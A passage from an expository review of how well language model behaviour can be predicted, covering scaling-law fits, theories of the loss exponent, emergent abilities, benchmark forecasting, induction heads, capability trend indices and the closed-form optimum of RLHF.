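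The practical advice held up better than the constants. DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Chinchilla used, and the refitted formula agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and concluded that its guidance is robust.

The fit remains ambiguous even after the fitting program is corrected. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method to four published series of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs and a series from Meta's Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched each series at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the series, the most pessimistic fit predicted that a given loss would require 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic fit did, depending on the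 series.

Part of the spread arose because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting may not be enough, however. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum whose compute forecasts still differed by a factor of about 75. They propose an algorithm that reports the whole range of forecasts consistent with the data, instead of the single curve that the standard method reports.

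These factors sound worse than the disagreement about the loss because the curve is nearly flat for large models, so a small error in the forecast loss becomes a very large error in the forecast compute. By the refitted constants, a developer would need ten times Chinchilla's compute to lower its loss by about 0.05.

The Chinchilla formula may also have the wrong form. It assumes one data exponent, β, for all model sizes, but when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each size in the recovered Chinchilla data, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had about half the formula's squared error on held-out runs. But the network provides no interpretable constants, and they used it only within the range of sizes they had measured.

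*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of coupling model size and data. On the Farseer collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error rose from 0.77 for interpolation to 2.46 for the furthest extrapolation, on the paper's scale. The new formula's error was about half as large for interpolation, at 0.41, but still rose to 2.32 for the furthest extrapolation. A formula's close fit to existing runs is therefore weak evidence that it will accurately predict runs far outside their range.

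### Explanations of the exponent

A theory of the exponent would have to explain why the loss falls as a power law and why the exponent is, for example, 0.35 rather than 1. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of them based on the structure of the data.

One explanation of how loss falls with model size starts from the number of independent ways in which the data varies. The inputs to a network may be long lists of numbers and still lie close to a surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension d. If a network with N weights can divide this surface into about N patches and learn a simple approximation on each, the patches are about N^(−1/d) wide. If the error also shrinks as a fixed power of the patch width, the loss falls as a power of N with an exponent proportional to 1/d. This gives a clear prediction for data such as images, where one can try to measure d. The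 argument is harder to apply to text because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold.

Another explanation (Michaud et al., 2023) treats the loss as a sum over many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Suppose that lacking the k-th most common skill adds a loss proportional to 1/k^1.3, and that a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to the sum of 1/k^1.3 over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−0.3). Learning ten times as many skills therefore halves the remaining loss. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of weights, the exponent for N is 0.3. The mathematics works, but the figure 1.3 depends on how often each skill is needed. Unless someone can list the skills and count them in the text, that figure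 has to come from the measured loss, so the theory can explain the curve but not predict it.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) relies more on the network itself. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause interference, since activating one feature slightly activates the others. When a network packs many directions into m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is proportional to 1/m, for the same reason that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues found in a toy model that when superposition is strong, the loss is also proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most common features cleanly,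 and the exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall off.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, found strong superposition in them and report that the scaling matches the toy model. It also roughly matches the Chinchilla fit if we assume that depth grows in proportion to width m. The number of weights N then grows like m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3), and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the measured 0.34 or 0.35. Of these explanations, this one comes nearest to deriving an exponent from the layout. But the layout doesn't guarantee strong superposition, which Liu and colleagues found only by looking inside trained models, and the argument covers model size but not the amount of training text.

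### An exponent calculated from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) considers models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of training text limits them. Its central idea is that more training text lets a model use words further back.

The derivation needs two measurements of the text. The first is Hₙ, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. More context can't make the best prediction worse, so Hₙ falls as n grows, towards a limit H∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap closes as a power law:

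Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second measurement concerns pairs of tokens at distance n. For every pair in the vocabulary, a table lists the difference between how often the two tokens occur n places apart and how often they would do so by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern, which falls with distance, again roughly as a power law, n^(−β). This β describes the text and is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.

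A model never sees all possible text, only a sample of P tokens. Frequencies counted in the sample have random errors of about 1/√P, just as an opinion poll does. A pattern at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), up to a constant. Solving for n gives the longest useful context:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

With a small collection of stories, for example, a model may learn how a word depends on the word before it but have too few examples to detect the influence of a word forty places back. If the model makes good use of everything within n* and none of what lies beyond it, its loss is about the best possible loss for a context of that length. Putting n* into the formula for Hₙ gives

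loss − H∞ ∝ (P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is larger, and learning is faster, if context is very informative (a large γ) or if distant patterns remain strong enough to detect (a small β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on larger and larger portions of each and measured how fast the loss fell.

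| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Range allowed by errors in γ and β | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest datasets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured exponent, all datasets fitted | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Useful context with ten times the data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
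| Gap to H∞ with ten times the data | 35% smaller | 28% smaller |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. For TinyStories, ten times the data lengthens the useful context by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or 3.7, and multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.185), or 0.65. Halving the gap would take about 42 times the data for TinyStories and about 137 times for WikiText, because a small difference between the exponents makes a large difference to the amount of data needed.

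The measured exponents agree with the predictions to within the stated errors, but the agreement is looser than it appears from the two predicted figures. On TinyStories the exponent drifted downwards as the researchers included larger datasets, and once the fit included nine or more of them, the exponent's 95% interval no longer contained 0.185. The theory allows for some drift, because it must fail once the useful context approaches the longest context the network can read. On WikiText the range for β is so wide that any measured exponent from 0.12 to 0.17 would have agreed with the prediction.

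In a more demanding test, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss for predictions from exactly n previous tokens against the amount of data, with a separate curve for each n. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make the curves coincide. For the GPT-2-style networks, they largely did. For the Llama-style network trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this mismatch.

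### Whether the derivation starts from first principles

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as a prediction from first principles with no free parameters. It has no free parameters in the sense that they didn't adjust γ or β to match the measured exponent. Whether it is a prediction from first principles depends on what counts as a principle. Both γ and β are statistics of a particular collection of text, not properties of transformers, so a prediction from the mechanism alone can't use them. The same networks have different exponents on TinyStories and WikiText because the texts differ.

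Measuring γ also required trained language models. Hₙ can't be estimated by counting sequences when contexts are long, because almost every sequence of ten or twenty tokens occurs only once. The researchers therefore trained networks and used the networks' loss at each context length as an upper bound on Hₙ. They took γ from the network with the most training data, so they measured it after the largest training run and did not use it to forecast that run.

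However, the procedure isn't simply circular, because for short contexts the loss stops changing once a network has enough data, so it depends more on the text than on the network. On TinyStories, Llama-style transformers gave similar values, as did non-transformer models, including one that looks up matching sequences in the text. A developer could perhaps measure γ on smaller models and use it to forecast the loss of larger ones. On WikiText, though, the loss had stopped changing only for the shortest contexts, and the central value of γ is based on three points.

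A further difficulty is that the formula includes the limit H∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the loss without subtracting this floor, both when they estimated γ and when they measured the final exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is. The comparison between prediction and measurement may still be valid, since both omit the floor, but the slopes may hold only over the range tested and change as the loss approaches its floor.

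The derivation depends on the architecture because it assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within n*, so that the length of that context limits how well it predicts. If the model learned slowly within n*, its loss would fall at that slower rate, whatever the text's statistics. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption on a GPT-2-style network trained on TinyStories. At context lengths of up to 12 tokens, the network's loss approached its floor faster than the rate given by the predicted exponent, as the assumption requires.

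Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods (which learn from a fixed set of features) and simple tables of word sequences to violate the assumption, because the number of possible contexts grows very quickly with length. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position, learn from less data than transformers. Using the formula therefore requires knowing only a little about the architecture, mainly that the network is deep and learns good features quickly. The details of attention hardly matter if the same exponent holds for many deep designs, as Cagnetta and colleagues suggest it might.

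The tests were also small. Most of the networks had about 98 million weights, and the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models process more than 100,000 tokens at a time and train on trillions. In WikiText, the strength of the patterns falls at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it, and the prediction used only the first rate. According to the theory, the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts. Forecasting the loss of a much larger model would therefore require measuring patterns at these longer distances, where they are weakest and hardest to separate from noise.

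### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues question whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. They built networks of 8,192 nodes with about 50,000 connections placed at random. A random walk on such a network moves from the current node to one of its neighbours, each with equal probability. They recorded many walks, treated the nodes as tokens and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, and the influence of earlier steps on the walk decays exponentially, so the data contains no power laws.

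The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for network size and 0.75 for the amount of data. Power laws fitted the measurements better than exponential curves, with about 7 times less squared error for size and 24 times less for data.

Counting, the simplest method of learning, gives a natural baseline for this experiment. The next node depends only on the current one, so the task is to learn a table of probabilities, which can be estimated by counting. The squared error of a counted frequency is proportional to 1/D, so the excess loss of a counting program also falls like 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformers did worse, with an exponent of 0.75, and nothing in the walks explains that number. It must depend on how gradient descent trains this kind of network, but no one has derived it.

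Barkeshli's result doesn't refute Cagnetta's formula. In a random walk, the current node contains all the useful information, so a longer context can't lower the loss, and the improvement has to come from better use of a context of length one. Cagnetta's theory leaves out this kind of improvement because it assumes it is fast. The random walks show that it can produce a power law by itself, so a power law in a training curve doesn't show that longer useful context caused it.

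The researchers then changed the data step by step to make it more like language. They trained two-layer transformers first on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, with probabilities taken from web text, then on text produced by a one-layer transformer, then on text produced by a two-layer transformer, and finally on the web text itself. The exponent for model size was 0.98 on the first dataset, 0.55 on the second and about 0.50 on the last two. The exponent for data varied less, between about 0.41 and 0.55. The training data clearly affects how much a network gains from size.

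The training method may also affect the size exponent. With μP, a set of rules for scaling learning rates and starting weights, the exponent on web text was about 0.50, compared with 0.35 under the usual conventions. The two experiments also used different context lengths and batch sizes, so Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They add that small networks often fall short because gradient descent fails to find good weights that do exist. If each size were trained with the best possible method for it, the power law for size might disappear altogether.

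The networks in these experiments were small, the exponents for random walks depended on a careful search for good training settings, and almost all the exponents shifted with the range of sizes included in the fit. Natural language seemed to give steadier results. The random walks are good evidence that power laws can arise without power-law data, but they don't show how much of a language model's curve arises that way.

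Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about the theory of deep learning in general, judge that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. They cite Cagnetta's work as recent progress and note that the exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimiser as well as the data. Even a reliable theory of the exponents would predict only how steeply the loss falls. Predicting its value also requires E, A and B, which none of the explanations above provides.

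## Predicting which abilities larger models will have

A developer who can forecast a larger model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Levinstein gives the example of three-digit arithmetic. Language models began to do it once they reached a certain size, though nobody had trained them for it specifically. Getting sums right lowers the loss a little, but he sees no way anyone could have predicted the size at which this would happen.

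The loss is an average over all the text, and most abilities affect only a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to almost zero, but the average loss falls by only 0.00005. The published and refitted Chinchilla formulas give losses that differ by about 0.04 even at Chinchilla's own size, nearly a thousand times as much. So a forecast of the average loss can't show whether the model will have learned to add.

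### Sudden gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, scores stay close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then climb well above it. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit numbers took the full 175 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. By definition, nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending a line through the scores of smaller models.

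The threshold for a given ability can vary between models. DeepMind's Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher both beat guessing on MMLU after about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, although Gopher has four times as many weights. Wei and colleagues point out that better training text might lower a threshold further.

Reasoning from the mechanism can mislead, as a test called Word in Context shows. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its left-to-right architecture or its next-token objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same kind as GPT-3, later beat chance with 540 billion weights while still reading only from left to right.

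### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that larger models get each token right slightly more often, with no jump anywhere. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, then

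probability of a correct answer ≈ p^L

where p is the probability of getting one token right. The formula treats the tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't, but the curves still resemble the published ones.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Correct 5-token answers | Correct 30-token answers | Wrong tokens out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.1% | 6 |
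| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 74% | 0.3 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, but the share of 30-token answers with no errors rises from almost zero to three quarters. If a researcher plotted only that share, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under either exact match or a metric that awards 1 if the model gives the right option the highest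 probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a metric with a sharp threshold.

This is good evidence that a jump in a score needn't come from a sudden change in the network, but it helps less with forecasting. Someone who uses a model for arithmetic needs the whole answer to be right, so we need to forecast the exact score. The formula converts per-token loss into that score, since p^L equals exp(−L × loss), but it magnifies errors in the forecast loss. If the forecast is 0.03 per token, the model should get 41% of 30-token answers right. If the true loss is 0.01 higher or lower, that figure becomes 30% or 55%.

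The loss in this formula is also the loss on one particular task, which the general scaling law doesn't provide. Wei and colleagues had measured it for six BIG-Bench tasks. It fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't predict from this the size at which the scores would rise.

### Jumps and declines that the metric doesn't explain

Wei and colleagues had already called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden gains also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors don't accumulate over a string of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric for single choices also has a threshold. When they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps on such tasks disappeared for Google's LaMDA models. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting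 Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a continuous measure based on probabilities for MMLU and for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still found that performance stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

Some jumps in ability depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. If only one network is trained at each size, the curve of performance against size looks smooth while successive networks fall in the same group, and jumps when they switch from the worse group to the better one. In such cases, a forecaster can at best give the odds of success. This matters because developers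 rarely train their largest model more than once.

Other scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The formula p^L can't account for this, because it always rises when p rises. If a model's average loss improves while its score on a task gets worse, either the model must have become worse at that kind of text, or the wrong answers must have gained more probability than the right one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found inverse scaling on benchmarks that developers commonly use, along with scores that rise and then fall.

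### Forecasting benchmark scores

The best-known forecast of a language model's ability concerns GPT-4. Before the model finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve a selection of programming problems, according to the company's 2023 technical report. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was accurate. The selection left out the hardest problems and relied on ones that several smaller models could already solve some of the time, so the forecast didn't test whether anyone can predict an ability that no smaller model has.

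Snell and colleagues regard the point at which models start to beat chance on a task as the main dividing line. After that point, forecasts of later models can be very accurate. Before it, forecasters have only chance-level scores, which don't indicate when improvement will start or whether it will come at all.

Many forecasts now proceed in two steps. A scaling law first gives the larger model's loss, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts the loss into a score. In the best case this curve is a simple exponential:

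score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Predicting a model's loss first, and then its abilities from that loss, helps because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to have similar scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that this holds across sizes, training settings, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, as long as the models were trained on the same text. If that is right, the architecture affects abilities mainly by changing the loss, and the training text determines which abilities go with a given loss.

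These curves have a poor record. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had fitted them, and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Their classification covers one study's models, but the tasks and training texts are standard.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text seemed better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. Lourie, Hu and Cho could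 explain the difference for one of the three, a yes-or-no reading test, where one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend.

Poor tuning may explain part of this record. In the 2026 paper, Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 34 million weights and varied the learning rate and other settings. They couldn't find even the scaling law for the loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small networks are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster who tunes them badly starts from distorted data. However, better tuning can't fix the second step if the score doesn't follow the loss.

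### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified one point where predictability is lost. They traced how scores are calculated for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write, then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and finally checks whether the right option has the largest share.

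For each question, they measured how closely the result at each step correlated with training compute. On a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of them at the first step. After the division by the listed options, it was above 0.75 for only 40%, and the final check reduced the correlations further.

The wrong options cause this. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with almost nothing for the others. A larger model gives the same two answers 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, as a scaling law would predict, but the right answer's share of their combined probability has dropped from 67% to 44%, and the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability moves among particular wrong answers, which no scaling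 law for the loss covers.

The result also weakens the 2023 paper's suggested remedy of switching to a continuous metric such as the Brier score. The Brier score depends on the wrong answers as much as accuracy does, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that switching to it didn't restore the lost predictability. They suggest working out separate scaling laws for the wrong answers.

### Forecasts that use more than the loss

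*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, rather than fitting a formula, to extend other models' accuracy curves from their past scores and their losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. But the network doesn't explain why a score will rise, and its error on a particular task could be much larger than the average.

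Developers can also base forecasts on benchmark scores. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which assume that a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between models. They estimate these factors from published benchmark results and relate them to compute within each model family, so developers can use data from other companies' models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) relies on the same pattern. It assembles 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations, and predicts a model's missing scores from a few known ones. This can save developers a lot of testing, but it requires some scores from a finished model, so it can't forecast the abilities of an untrained one.

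Snell and colleagues attacked the hardest case, in which every existing model scores at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task lets it leave chance level earlier than prompting does, and that more examples move this point further towards weaker models. They described the score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

so that it stays at the chance level B until the pretraining loss L drops below a threshold E. They fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples D, and found that the threshold followed the curve

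E = k × (log D)^α + C

They extended this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, and so estimated the loss at which a model could do the task without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the estimates were within 0.1 of the true threshold, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. It is the most direct attempt so far to predict an ability before it appears, though Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which stronger models had already shown the jump. Fourfold is also a short range, since the step from GPT-3's three-digit sums to its five-digit ones took about 13 times the compute. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, an error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to about four times the compute for a model with 3 billion weights, so the largest errors are about as big as the range itself.

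### Induction heads

A forecaster who knew which circuit produces an ability could watch for the circuit instead of extrapolating scores. The best-studied candidate is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined in 34 transformers. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again, it makes "Dursley" more probable. The circuit works as follows:

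1. In an earlier layer, an attention head at every position looks at the token just before it and copies that token's identity. The position of "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the query at the new "Mrs" matches keys at positions that came after an earlier "Mrs", so most of the attention goes to "Dursley".
3. The second head copies the token it has found and raises that token's score for the next position.

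The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

The circuit needs two layers because the second head's keys depend on what the first head has written. In a one-layer network, the key at "Dursley" comes only from the word itself and its position, so it contains no information about "Mrs". A second head in the same layer doesn't help, since both heads read the same unprocessed input. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do the task. This prediction about a recognisable ability comes from the architecture alone.

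Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning in general, meaning a model's ability to use information from earlier in a text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. It settled at nearly the same value for models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such rise in in-context learning.

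To test whether induction heads cause the gain, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the position before it. This lets one layer do what normally takes two. They predicted that one-layer models should now acquire in-context learning and that deeper models might acquire it sooner, and both happened. The prediction meets a high standard because they derived it from the circuit and it could have failed. They also removed induction heads from small trained models. In those without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

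The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training and did not remove any heads from the largest models. They acknowledge that something else that develops in the same period, such as a general ability to combine layers, may contribute to both the heads and the gain.

Induction heads can also explain how a model gets worse at particular texts while its average loss improves. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter*. When induction heads formed, models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

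### When a circuit will form

Knowing that a circuit can form doesn't reveal when it will. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived how long induction heads take to form in a modified transformer trained on a simplified task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions matter for the head's emergence. Within those three, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. The derivation follows gradient descent step by step and comes close to a prediction from the mechanism alone. However, it gives only a rate of growth for an artificial task and doesn't predict when the head would appear in a model trained on web text.

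Real training runs also vary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the Pythia models, an open family with ten runs from different random seeds at each size studied. In one test the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. At smaller sizes some runs never learned the task, and the rest learned it at widely different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

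In each successful run, the probability of the right answer rose suddenly between one saved snapshot and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot and imposed them on the earlier one, without changing its weights. This immediately produced most of the ability, so the earlier network could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right parts of the text. The same was true for tasks that involved completing a pattern or identifying who receives something in a sentence. The runs share an architecture, a training text and a learning rule, so those three together are not enough to predict when the ability will appear.

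### Progress measures and early warning

If a circuit grows gradually while the score stays flat, measuring the circuit could give advance warning of a jump in the score. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can work in small transformers that learn clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Such a network soon gets all its training sums right but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same sums, it begins to get the new ones right too, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

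Nanda and colleagues worked out the whole algorithm that their networks had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2. Once the researchers knew which waves the network used for this, they could measure, in earlier snapshots, how well that part of the computation worked by itself and how much the rest still relied on memorised sums.

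These measures changed smoothly. The network first memorised its training sums, then built up the circular algorithm alongside them, and finally removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose only long after the algorithm had begun to form. Someone with these measurements could have predicted the jump. But Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by analysing a network that had already made the jump, and designed the measurements afterwards.

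There seems to be no published case in which researchers used a circuit to predict an ability in a frontier model before anyone had observed it. In-context learning attracted attention with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the account of induction heads came later. Baherwani and colleagues likewise needed the later snapshot, which had the ability, to know which attention patterns the earlier one lacked. To make a real forecast, researchers would have to start with an ability that no model has, work out a circuit that could produce it, and find parts of that circuit in existing models. People can design such a circuit by hand for repeating a pattern, but nobody has a comparable design for finding a new mathematical proof or repairing a large program.

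### Trends in the scores themselves

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past results, without using the weights or the loss. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before.

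Continuing that rate from GPT-5 for 13 months gives 166, one point below Astra's actual score. The calculation is retrospective, but it uses only information available months before Astra's release. The older rate, about 8 points a year, would have taken GPT-4's score only to about 153 by the same date. So a straight line did very well after 2024 but would have done badly across the change of pace, and there was no sign of that change in the earlier scores. The index also can't show which abilities a 17-point rise will bring.

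METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete scale called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

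The upward trend in the horizon is clear, but forecasts depend heavily on which years the forecaster uses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Over the next year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 17 at the faster rate and 3.6 at the slower one. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would mean growth by a factor of 8.

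Expert judgement has not done better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of specialists, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel includes computer scientists who know how transformers work, but the typical forecast on these benchmarks was still too low.

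## Predicting the outcome of RLHF from its equations

RLHF looks easier to forecast than pretraining because its objective has an exact solution. If we know the starting model's probabilities and the reward for every answer, we can calculate the probabilities that the best possible fine-tuned model would give. The solution has no terms for attention, layers or any other part of the transformer. It also leaves out errors in the reward and the path that training takes, so researchers have had to measure the effects of both.

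### The optimum

For a given prompt, let p₀(A) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer A, and p(A) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. RLHF tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

J = Σ p(A) R(A) − β Σ p(A) ln [p(A) / p₀(A)]

The sums run over all possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since R(A) equals β ln exp(R(A)/β), both sums fit into one:

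J = −β Σ p(A) ln [p(A) / (p₀(A) exp(R(A)/β))]

The products p₀(A) exp(R(A)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

p*(A) = p₀(A) exp(R(A)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J = β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

where the last term is the KL divergence of p from p*. The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree, so J is largest when p equals p*. The best fine-tuned model therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

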